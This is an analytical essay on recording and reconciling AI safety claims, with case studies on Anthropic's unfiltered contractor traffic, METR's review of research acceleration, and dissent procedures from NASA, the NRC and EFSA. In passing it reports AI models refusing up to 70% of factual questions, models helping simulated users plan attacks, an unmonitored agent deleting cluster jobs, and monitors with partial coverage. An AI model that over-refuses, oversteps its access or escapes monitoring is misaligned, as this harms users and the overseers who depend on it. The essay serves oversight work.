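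Both entries also come from a document Anthropic wrote. The company deserves credit for publishing such unwelcome advice, but it chose which passages to quote, so a careful register would also include Apollo's full report if it became available.

### The evidence needed to check each claim

A register shows whether claims are compatible, but two compatible claims can both be wrong. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes addressing this by listing the evidence an outsider would need to check each claim. It divides safety claims into five types.

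| Type of claim | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|
| The model refuses harmful requests | The requests, the judging method, the scoring rules and the model version |
| Training reduced harmful behaviour | The training settings, the reward model, the test procedure and the model before this training |
| Outside testers found no dangerous help | The test procedure, the range of questions, the threshold and the reason for choosing it |
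| The model resists attempts to bypass its rules | The attempts, the rules, the scoring method and the model version |
| The model poses a low risk overall | The scope and methods of the assessment, the scoring criteria and the assessors' qualifications |

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that more important claims tend to be harder to check. Anyone can usually rerun an ordinary image-recognition test, but a developer's conclusion that a model poses little risk to society often comes with no method an outsider could follow. They want researchers who submit papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to list each safety claim with its scope, its evidence and any uncertainty caused by limited access. The evidence could be public, open to confidential reviewers, or closed to everyone. If it is closed to everyone, the researchers could mention the claim but not use it to argue that a model is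 below a danger threshold.

A developer could add this to its register as a tenth field, "who can check it". The rule for closed evidence is more debatable. Some tests of whether a model helps with weapons may be too dangerous to show even to confidential reviewers, in which case the rule would weaken claims about the risks people most want to understand. But the rule would give developers a strong reason to find reviewers they trust. Readers also should not have to accept a claim merely because its evidence is secret.

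Vishwarupe and colleagues argue a case in this paper. They did not sample safety claims and count how many lacked each kind of evidence, so their statements about what is "typically" missing are informed judgements, based partly on other people's measurements, such as a 2025 transparency index on which AI companies averaged 40 out of 100.

### What three model reports left out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Under STREAM, a report should include several of the fields in a claim register, such as the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

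Two analysts independently scored most of the tests on each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. All three researchers then resolved any disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and invited the companies to object. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully satisfied by at least one system card, and another eight were at best partly satisfied. No card met the remaining seven. No company gave an example question, fully described how it had drawn out the model's best performance, or specified what result would prove its conclusion wrong.

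Individual tests met far fewer criteria than all the tests combined. The best-reported test of o3 met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best for Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23. No test of Gemini met more than five of 19. A developer could therefore improve its reporting a good deal by copying what its competitors already disclose.

Omitting a test's answer format changed what readers would conclude about o3. OpenAI tested o3 on questions about fixing virology experiments, asking it to choose one correct answer, and reported a score of 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Results with the same test name therefore showed either no improvement or a clear improvement, and only the answer format explained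 the difference. A register should therefore include the test's format under its source.

Another reason the Gemini results were hard to interpret is that Google showed Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten earlier Gemini models but did not include scores for human experts. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the others. The comparison is rough for one test because the experts had taken a harder version.

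The three researchers chose companies that already reported in unusual detail, so the industry average was probably worse. The system cards came out before the STREAM standard, which McCaslin had helped write. The scores measure how well the companies described their tests, so a badly designed test could still score well.

### Silent changes to safety frameworks

Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons, which had referred to models that could "significantly help" attackers. In August, the company conceded that its models might do this but judged that they did not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Under the old wording, Anthropic might have had to report that a model had crossed the threshold.

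Anthropic announced that change. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often developers leave such changes unannounced. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and their changelogs and announcements, then traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequences. Zhu then asked whether someone reading only the developer's own account of the revision would learn about the change.

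Some accounts mentioned a change only vaguely, so Zhu calculated two rates:

- strict rate = (unmentioned changes + vaguely mentioned changes) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = unmentioned changes ÷ all material changes

The strict rate was 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%), and the lenient rate was 30%. So for about a third of the changes, readers could tell that something in an area had changed, but not what had changed or in which direction.

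Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. This could mean they prefer to publicise good news, but it doesn't prove that anyone set out to hide the weakenings. The people who write a changelog may not know about every change their colleagues made.

Developers left fewer changes unmentioned when they listed more changes separately, regardless of the announcement's length. A redline, which marks every deletion and addition, worked best. Zhu traced one redlined revision of Anthropic's policy in full and found five material changes, all marked. Without the redline, readers relying on the version history and changelog would have missed or only vaguely understood two of them. But readers of a redline still have to work out which of its many marks matter.

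The size of the effect is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. An AI system from the Claude family did the first round of coding, and Zhu checked 244 of the 710 entries individually and a small sample of the rest. No other person coded the changes independently. The rule for mixed cases also raised the share of weakenings, because a commitment that became stricter in one way and looser in another counted as weakened. But Zhu's corrections moved 46 changes from "silent" to "vaguely mentioned", which lowered the lenient rate.

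A register's threshold field should contain the framework's version and the threshold's full wording. The person keeping the register should also save a copy of the framework. Developers replaced nine of the files in Zhu's collection with different text under the same web address or version label, so a link may lead to a threshold that did not exist when someone made the claim. Developers have some legal duties to explain revisions, but these do not require them to list every changed commitment.

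### Comparing the claims with what is running

The entries in a register can all agree because everyone who wrote them had the same mistaken belief about the company's systems. This happened with Anthropic's biological classifiers, filters that were missing from its contractors' traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. Comparing the company's earlier documents would not have revealed the gap. Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic disclosed it deep in the August report, in section 4.5.8.2.2.

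In a safeguards report in May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it let some users access its models without the classifiers, and that it manually checked whether their organisations were legitimate, followed its policies and had good information security. The February 2026 risk report was more specific. One life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, a product for the US government was open to people with security clearances, and other exemptions applied to "a few hundred total users". At large organisations, Anthropic had also begun exempting only the individual employees who needed it. It rated the risk of its models helping someone produce a known chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible".

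Meanwhile, roughly 50,000 contractors were using Anthropic's models with no blocking classifiers. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, and many of the vendors had no screening that would have stopped even someone seeking a known weapon. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic had not knowingly exempted them, so "a few hundred" may have been an accurate count of the exemptions it had granted. But readers would have taken it as the number of other people who could use the models without the filter, which was about 50,000 higher.

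The setting that stopped the classifiers from blocking also stopped their alerts, so reading the alerts would not have exposed the problem. Anthropic could have found it by comparing the number of exchanges its models handled with the number the classifiers examined. Regular tests would also have worked, with staff using every route to the model to send a harmless request that the filter should block. In February Anthropic reported that it had given less priority to checking conversations after the fact because it had not found this useful enough. Such checks might also have revealed the gap if they had covered the contractors' platforms.

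Press accounts do not explain what led Anthropic to find the gap, but they describe an outside tip in April about a separate problem on the same platforms. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which let them use several models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Investigating the stolen key could have led staff to the older gap, but none of these accounts connects the two.

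Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from people whose job was to try to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the 378 chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the danger to the public, partly because most conversations were short and the company expects building a weapon to require weeks or months of help.

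The search is reassuring about ordinary contractors but is weaker evidence about a determined attacker. Anthropic acknowledged that one of its vendors could probably have hired such a person, and that a job testing the models' defences would have given them the access they needed. Their questions would then have looked like part of the job. Staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged conversations of that kind. Reading the other 348 would have taken little work compared with searching 133 million exchanges.

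Anthropic also corrected its February rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The higher misalignment rating is a separate change, based on what models had done in cybersecurity tests. The two changes are easy to confuse because they involve the same words, but a register that names the threat for each claim would keep them apart.

Other safeguards need the same comparison. Anthropic could truthfully say "We monitor how our staff use our models", but the amount of monitoring varies widely. One of its automated monitors checks 25% of the consequential actions taken by common coding agents and 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools, according to ai.rud.is. In one case, an agent outside this monitoring deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster, and Anthropic learned about it from the missing jobs. A register should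 therefore record which routes each safeguard covers, what share of traffic it examines and when someone last checked that it was running.

Anthropic has tried using a model to make some of these comparisons. It gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misalignment section of the August report misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew. Anthropic published the resulting review, which took the model 24 minutes. The review found no statement that the writers appeared to know was false, but it flagged that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, which Anthropic had cited as reassurance, had repeatedly failed. Anthropic called the criticism fair and said the failures would have been worth covering in more detail if there had been more time.

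A model can search far more internal records than a human reviewer could in the same time, so it is well suited to finding claims that don't match operations. But Mythos 5 acknowledged that it was assessing claims about itself and related models, which makes it a poor final judge. Employees should check its findings against the records. They should also search for problems it missed, since a model with dangerous goals would have reason to leave out the most important ones.

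## Finding out why two assessments differ

A claim register can show that two teams reached different answers about a model, but someone still has to find out why. The quickest checks should come first. Questions of motive, such as whether the developer played down a danger or the evaluator exaggerated one, should come last because they are hard to settle, while most other explanations take only minutes or days to test.

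Suppose Larch's internal team makes 50 attempts to get dangerous biology help from the model and succeeds 4 times, while an outside team succeeds 11 times in 50 attempts. The table lists eight possible explanations for the difference in the order the teams should check them.

| Possible cause | What to do | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Calculate how often two equally successful teams would get results this far apart, then run more trials | The gap shrinks as the teams add trials |
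| Model version | Compare build numbers, then run both tests on one build | The gap disappears when both teams use the same build |
| Test set-up and effort | Exchange instructions, scoring rules, transcripts and hours worked | The outside team succeeds mostly with long or disguised requests, or late in its work |
| Access to evidence | List what each team saw, and show each team the rest | A team changes its answer after reading the other's material |
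| Date | Check when each team collected its evidence | Someone changed the filter between the two tests |
| Definition of the threshold | Ask each team to write down a result that would cross it | The teams accept each other's numbers but disagree about whether Larch is over the threshold |
| Threat considered | Ask each team who would cause the harm, and how | The teams agree once they rate novices and trained biologists separately |
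| Judgement or incentive | Ask each team to explain its remaining reasoning, and look at its past decisions | The teams still disagree after every other check |

The register should already contain the model version, date and threshold, so the teams can do some of these checks by reading it.

The two teams should also ask whether a difference they find between their tests is big enough to explain the results. For example, if the outside team used a later build, the internal team can repeat its test on that build before both teams blame the build. If the internal team now succeeds 5 times instead of 4, the build explains very little, and the teams should go on to the next check.

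The effort testers put in often matters more than people expect. Testers who fail to get dangerous help from Larch one day might still get it with more time, so a failure is weaker evidence than a success. If the outside team had a higher success rate because it spent three weeks on the problem instead of three days, its rate is the better guide to what a determined attacker could do. But it may also have counted vague answers as successes. To find out, the teams could remove their names from all 100 transcripts and have a third person grade them.

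Some disagreements remain after all the facts have been checked. Two honest people can disagree about how much the same test results show about real use. The effect of incentives is harder to identify, because reviewers seldom know how far their employer's interests have influenced them. A single judgement that suits the employer is little evidence of bias, but there is more reason for suspicion if a developer has settled ten doubtful questions and every answer made its model look safer. The same applies if an evaluator whose reputation depends on finding problems always decides such questions the other way.

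### Four successes against eleven

The internal team's success rate is 8% and the outside team's is 22%. Together they succeeded 15 times in 100 attempts, or 15%. If both teams really had that rate, chance alone would typically move the difference between them by about 7 percentage points either way:

√(0.15 × 0.85 × (1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.0714

A standard test, the two-proportion z-test, divides the observed difference by this number:

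z = (0.22 − 0.08) ÷ 0.0714 ≈ 1.96

By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if z is above about 1.96, so this result is right at that threshold. If the outside team had succeeded 10 times instead of 11, z would have been 1.73.

The z-test relies on an approximation that works poorly with so few successes. Fisher's exact test avoids this approximation by counting all the ways of dividing 15 successes between two groups of 50. If the teams were equally likely to succeed, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 9% of the time (p ≈ 0.09), which is above the usual cut-off of 5%. The evaluator could therefore call the difference significant while the developer called it insignificant, each citing a standard test.

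Neither test proves a real difference. Chance alone would produce a result like this 9% of the time, which is not rare, especially for a developer that makes dozens of comparisons. In eleven such comparisons with no real differences, it should expect about one result like this.

But the tests don't exclude a real difference either. The 9% is calculated by assuming that the teams are equally successful, so it is not the probability that they are. Small tests can also miss real differences. If the true rates were 8% and 22%, two teams with 50 trials each would get a z above 1.96 only about half the time. The results are consistent with anything from almost no difference to a gap of about 28 percentage points, which would be very serious for a biology filter.

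More trials would help. If each team ran 200 and got the same rates, z would be about 3.9, and chance would be a very poor explanation for the difference. Both calculations rely on the trials being independent. If the outside team sent ten requests five times each, it learned less than it would have from 50 different requests, and the calculations overstate the strength of its evidence. Someone can look up the build numbers while the extra trials run.

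### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic's researchers reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much too willing to help simulated users with harmful projects, including making drugs and planning terrorist attacks. OpenAI had not stressed this in its own accounts of the models. Anthropic found that o3 behaved better and was in many respects at least as well aligned as its own models. OpenAI's researchers found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in some tests of factual accuracy. Anthropic could present this as caution, but users who needed an answer would probably call it a fault.

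Much of the difference between these findings and the developers' own could come from the test set-up. The companies relaxed some external safeguards for the exercise, so Anthropic's results don't show what ordinary ChatGPT users could get. Each company also knew its own models far better than its rival's, and OpenAI warned against treating the results as exact comparisons. Even so, each developer learned about behaviour that its own tests could easily miss.

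### The dispute over research speed at Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic and METR gave different accounts of how AI was affecting Anthropic's research. AI that helps to build better AI, known as recursive self-improvement or RSI, could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. In its August risk report, Anthropic therefore considered whether its models had crossed a threshold, which SiliconANGLE quotes as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". The threshold applies if the company observes such a speed-up or expects one. By the time it applies, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

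METR studied Anthropic's records from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 staff, and published two documents on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the pace of progress in October. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers what Anthropic wrote in August about the models it had in July.

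The timeline below separates the statements. Brinsa quotes the unredacted August report, and the two system card figures come from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Statement | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic, in an essay | 8 times as much as in 2024 | Code merged per engineer per day |
| August | Anthropic, in its public risk report | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | Speed of research with AI, compared with no AI |
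| August | Anthropic, in the unredacted report | Just below 2, and plausibly above it | The same |
| September | Anthropic, in its automation index | 26% | Share of AI research work that Claude "leads" |
| Autumn | Anthropic, in the Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times | Acceleration of progress |
| Autumn | Anthropic, in the Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times | Acceleration of progress |
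| 5 November | METR, in its assessment | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 | Pace at which models improve on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
| 5 November | METR, in its assessment | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth of benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with before |
| 5 November | METR, in its review | July's models had plausibly crossed the threshold | The August claim |
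| 5 November | Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, in a post | AI is speeding up research, but "it's hard to say exactly how much" | Speed of research |
| 10 November | Anthropic, in an amended S-1 filing | The company has met its threshold | Expected progress and the overall rate of progress |

### Faster staff, faster research and higher scores

The largest numbers are for individual employees. In informal Slack polls in October, staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers.

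Code is easier to count, but it is not a good measure of research either. Anthropic described the eightfold increase as "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality. Readers discussing a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, pointed out that if researchers spent half their time coding and the other half on work that AI can't speed up, even instant coding would let them finish projects only twice as fast. Most of the code in an eightfold increase would then add little to their research. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions in the post. AI also helps with work other than coding. By August it was at least a collaborator in over 90% of Anthropic's AI research work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

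The figure in that headline rose from below 1% in February to 26%. It is the share of work in which Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human oversight. Someone who hands over a quarter of their work doesn't necessarily finish a quarter sooner.

Research speeds up when people try more ideas and some of them succeed. One Anthropic researcher told METR that staff used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to code, and that they now try far more ideas. This probably helps a good deal, but an experiment that takes an afternoon to prepare may still have to wait for a training run, and may then fail.

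METR's benchmark estimate measures the models that come out of this research. It uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic apparently made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. The index reflects improvements from every cause, such as hiring or a new method. It also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it could overstate progress on open-ended work.

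Journalists sometimes garbled the finding. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* includes a summary that describes Anthropic as "accelerating AI development twice as fast as last year". METR had concluded that the models were improving twice as fast, which is a doubling of speed, not of acceleration.

### Differences with an ordinary explanation

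Most of these numbers don't conflict. Staff could feel 12 times as productive and an engineer could merge eight times as much code while the company's models improved twice as fast.

The benchmark figures of 1.7 and 1.9 differ because they cover different model versions. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR added unreleased models to the data, including three, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. Someone who counted only public releases could reasonably argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Including the internal models made a lasting change in pace look more likely.

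Measurement uncertainty is large enough to explain several other differences. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. According to Brinsa, different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. So a system card's "at least 1.5" is compatible with METR's "about 2".

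Two assessments can also differ because they cover different dates. Anthropic's August claim was about the models it had on 15 July, while METR's estimate of a doubling was for October. If research was accelerating, "not yet" could have been right in July but no longer true by October.

The two assessments also measure the speed-up against different baselines. In August Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what it would have been without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR compared the current pace with that of an earlier period, including every cause of the increase, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would have been 1.2. The speed-up would then be 2 by METR's measure but 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, by Anthropic's.

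This is only a rough calculation, because Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period. But it shows that a threshold such as "a doubling of the pace of progress" needs to specify whether it means the whole increase or only the part that AI caused.

How the threshold is defined also explains how Anthropic could report in August that it had not met the threshold and in November that it had. The company based the November statement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. It could therefore declare the threshold met without conceding that its August report was wrong.

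### Differences that remain

None of this answers METR's criticism of the August report. METR saw the unredacted version and other private data, and it judged the public claim as stated. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

On this point, Anthropic's private report was closer to METR's view than to Anthropic's public report. In the private report, Anthropic put its central estimate of the acceleration just below a factor of 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

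METR was right about the wording, because no available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2, and "not yet by a factor of 2" made a near tie sound like a clear result. Anthropic did say publicly that it was less confident than before that it had not met the threshold, but readers of that warning would not have learned how close the company's own estimate was.

Confidentiality is a weak excuse for the omission. Anthropic could have written "close to a factor of 2, and possibly above it" without revealing how it had sped up its research, and it published numerical estimates in system cards within months. Those estimates were lower than the private figure from August. Research had hardly slowed in the meantime, so the published estimates probably measured something different, perhaps only the growth in benchmark scores. A sentence in each system card could have explained the difference.

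It is also unclear how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, but its figure of 80% is a subjective estimate. Anthropic's staff had no consensus, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR's team also disagreed among themselves, although most of those involved believed progress had roughly doubled.

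Outsiders can't resolve this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. It also acknowledged that people who had seen all the evidence could interpret much of it in several ways. Removing the redactions would let outsiders check METR's reasoning but might not produce agreement. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks behind METR's forecast. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

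McCandlish, who is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, did not dispute METR's main finding. In the post reproduced by ETV Bharat, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

Incentives may have influenced the August wording, but the evidence is thin. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and crossing the threshold would have brought new expectations about security and monitoring, but rapid progress can also attract investors. Anthropic also invited METR in and gave it more access than it had expected, and in September Anthropic's chief executive publicly cited AI's role in building AI as a reason to slow down. METR has incentives too, since it needs developers to grant it access. But according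 to thezvi, its team had not expected to find much acceleration, so it was probably not looking for evidence for a conclusion it already held.

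## Settling a disagreement between reviewers

Once two review bodies know why their findings differ, someone has to decide what happens to the safety claim and to the model. The table lists six possible outcomes, and many disputes need more than one.

| Outcome | Who may choose it | What to write down |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the claim | The claim's owner, as soon as the error is clear | The old and new wording, the error, and every document that repeated it |
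| Narrow the claim | The owner, if the reviewers accept the narrower version | What the claim no longer covers, and who is now responsible for that part |
| Gather more evidence | Either reviewer may ask; the decision-maker sets the deadline | The new test, the result that would settle the question, and whether the release waits |
| Strengthen the safeguards | The decision-maker | The change, and the results of a new test with the change in place |
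| Refer the question upward | Either reviewer | The facts both sides accept, and each side's position and recommendation |
| Decide with recorded dissent | Only the person with the right to decide | The decision, the reviewer's finding in the reviewer's own words, and a reply to it |

Narrowing a claim is the easiest of these to abuse. If an evaluator gets past Larch's filter with disguised requests, the developer could limit its claim to direct requests. The new claim would be true, but customers could still disguise their requests, and no claim would cover disguised requests. The top-level claim about novices would also lose some of its support, so its owner would have to reconsider it.

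More evidence can help only if people decide in advance what results would settle the question. Otherwise the side that dislikes the first result can keep asking for tests until one supports its view.

### Overruling a reviewer without rewriting the finding

Recorded dissent means that the company keeps a reviewer's disagreement, and the reasons for it, with the decision the reviewer opposed. It depends on a rule that the decision-maker may overrule a reviewer but may not rewrite the finding and must answer it in writing.

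An executive may accept a risk that a reviewer rated "moderate", but should not change the rating to "low". Changing it takes back the judgement the executive delegated, and nobody reading the file later can tell that the reviewer objected. Reviewers should still correct their factual mistakes. Brundage and colleagues make the same distinction for outside audits, recommending that companies get a structured chance to correct facts but no undue influence over conclusions. The reviewer should make the correction, since an executive who edits the text can easily change more than the fact.

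The written answer has to address the reviewer's reason. "We took this concern very seriously" could be a reply to any objection. "This attack used a feature that we removed on 4 July" is much better, because the reviewer can check whether it's true.

NASA has a formal process of this kind in its programme management rules, NPR 7120.5. Team members can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or raise a dissenting opinion. If someone dissents, the two sides normally write a single document with the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. The document goes to the next level of management, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the NASA Administrator.

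In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" for the launch of the space shuttle Discovery. They worried that foam might break off the fuel tank and damage the shuttle, as it had on Columbia's fatal flight in 2003. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was too damaged to return.

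Discovery landed safely, but a single flight is weak evidence about that kind of risk. The record is more informative, because it shows that Griffin accepted a risk to the shuttle that his two senior advisers would not have taken, and why they let his decision stand. If he had persuaded them to change their votes to "go", later managers might have thought nobody was worried about the foam.

### Objecting to a decision from inside

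The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear plants, has a more detailed procedure. Employees can file a "non-concurrence" against a document that is still in draft, or a "differing professional opinion" against a position the agency has already taken. The NRC (2023) set out the second process in a directive with several features that an AI developer could copy:

- The objector can nominate members of the review panel, which normally has three people, including one of the nominees.
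- The panel writes a short summary of the issues and asks the objector to agree to it. This makes it harder to answer a weaker objection than the one the employee raised.
- The objector's qualifications and possible motives should play no part in the review.
- A decision-maker who finds the panel's report unclear or incomplete must ask for an addendum in writing, with a copy to the objector.

The panel's conclusions don't bind the decision-maker, who must give the objector a written decision with reasons. This is similar to the rule about overruling without rewriting. One weakness is that the decision-maker is normally the head of the office that produced the disputed document. Employees can appeal to the agency's executive director or, in some cases, to the commissioners, but contractors can't appeal. AI developers shouldn't copy that exception, since it would give outside evaluators fewer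 rights than staff.

A dispute over the Grand Gulf nuclear plant in Mississippi shows the procedure in use. When a cooling system was unavailable, operators there failed to check that they had another way to remove heat from the shut-down reactor. On 13 April 2017 an NRC panel unanimously rated the failure "Green", meaning very low safety significance. Eight days later one member withdrew support for the rating.

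The NRC's *DPO Case File for DPO-2017-009* contains the subsequent review, in which three reviewers found that the original panel should have met again and, if it still could not agree, referred the question to the regional administrator. Instead, staff exchanged emails and phone calls until the member filed a non-concurrence, which brought the question to the administrator about three months later than necessary. The reviewers agreed with the member that colleagues had not fully followed the process but upheld the Green rating. The member also complained that this second panel reported to the same official who had decided the non-concurrence.

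Such reviews can be slow. In July 2013, NRC employee Michael Peck objected to how the agency had enforced its requirements at the Diablo Canyon plant in California after new information about earthquakes emerged. The NRC aimed to decide within 120 days but took 302, according to its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request*. A government shutdown and slow receipt of information from the plant's owner contributed to the delay. Peck also questioned the independence of two proposed panel members because they worked in the same division as a colleague who had largely shaped the agency's position. One of the two served on the panel.

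An AI developer could release several models in 302 days. The NRC now wants to decide differing professional opinions in 11 to 21 business days, down from an earlier target of 135, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff rank each objection by its safety significance, check whether the agency has already answered it, and work on nothing else until they finish. Two trials took an average of 7.5 business days, but both were non-concurrences rather than differing professional opinions, and two cases are too few to show whether faster reviews are as thorough.

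### When neither body can overrule the other

Neither a developer nor an outside evaluator can overrule the other's opinion, though the developer can decline to follow the evaluator's advice. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002) sets out a procedure for this kind of disagreement in food safety. It requires the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to watch for conflicts between its scientific opinions and those of similar bodies. When EFSA finds one, it must contact the other body, make sure they share all the relevant information, and cooperate to resolve the conflict.

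If they can't settle the disagreement, Article 30 requires them to publish a joint report on the contested issues and the uncertainties in the data. A revision in November 2025 added a requirement to explain why they disagree, including differences in method. A separate article requires EFSA to publish minority opinions from its own expert panels. In exceptional cases of serious controversy or conflicting results, the European Commission can also ask EFSA to commission new studies to check the evidence.

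Many disagreements can be resolved. EFSA's *Cases of potential scientific divergence* (2018) lists three of its first four cases as "Solved" and the fourth, a dispute with the French food agency over the chemical bisphenol A, as "Confirmed".

EFSA later disagreed with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) too, over bisphenol A, which manufacturers use in some plastics and can linings. In 2023 EFSA cut the daily intake it considers tolerable by a factor of 20,000. The EMA, which deals with the chemical because it can get into medicines from packaging and equipment, did not accept the new limit.

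The joint report by EFSA and the EMA (2023) identifies where their reasoning diverges. Both accepted that mice exposed to bisphenol A had a higher percentage of a certain type of immune cell. EFSA treated this increase as harmful in itself, because other research links the cells to inflammatory diseases. The EMA wanted direct evidence that the increase leads to disease. The agencies concluded that they could not agree because their purposes, methods and definitions of harm differed.

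The EU then had to act without agreement. It banned bisphenol A in materials that touch food from 20 January 2025, according to the European Commission's *EU prohibition on the use and trade of Bisphenol A* (2025). Anyone who thinks the ban was a mistake can find the disputed step in the joint report. In November 2026 METR and Anthropic could have used a similar document to show whether they disagreed about the speed of Anthropic's research or mainly about how the company had described it in public.

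### Glyphosate: hazard and risk

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. Newspapers and campaigners often presented the two conclusions as contradictory.

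A common explanation is that the two bodies answered different questions. The EU's food regulation defines a hazard as something with the potential to cause harm, while risk also depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. IARC assesses hazards, so its categories reflect the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer, not how many cancers it causes at the doses people receive. EFSA also assesses risk, and set a daily intake of glyphosate that it considered safe.

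AI evaluators can differ in the same way. One may test Larch with its filter off, which can reveal a hazard, while another tests the public service, which helps to measure the risk.

But the distinction between hazard and risk explains only part of the glyphosate dispute. EFSA's statement was also about hazard, so EFSA and IARC did disagree on that question. IARC used only publicly available evidence, while EFSA also had unpublished industry studies. IARC considered commercial weedkillers as well as pure glyphosate, while EFSA concentrated on the pure substance. They also interpreted some of the same tumours in mice and rats differently. AI developers should be careful about dismissing an evaluator's finding as an answer to a different question, because part of it may be about the same one.

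### One opinion from several auditors

Financial auditors have to give investors a single opinion on a company's accounts. Under International Standard on Auditing 220 (Revised), the partner in charge can't date the audit report until the team has resolved its differences of opinion. American rules require auditors to record disagreements about final conclusions on significant matters in the audit file, which investors don't see.

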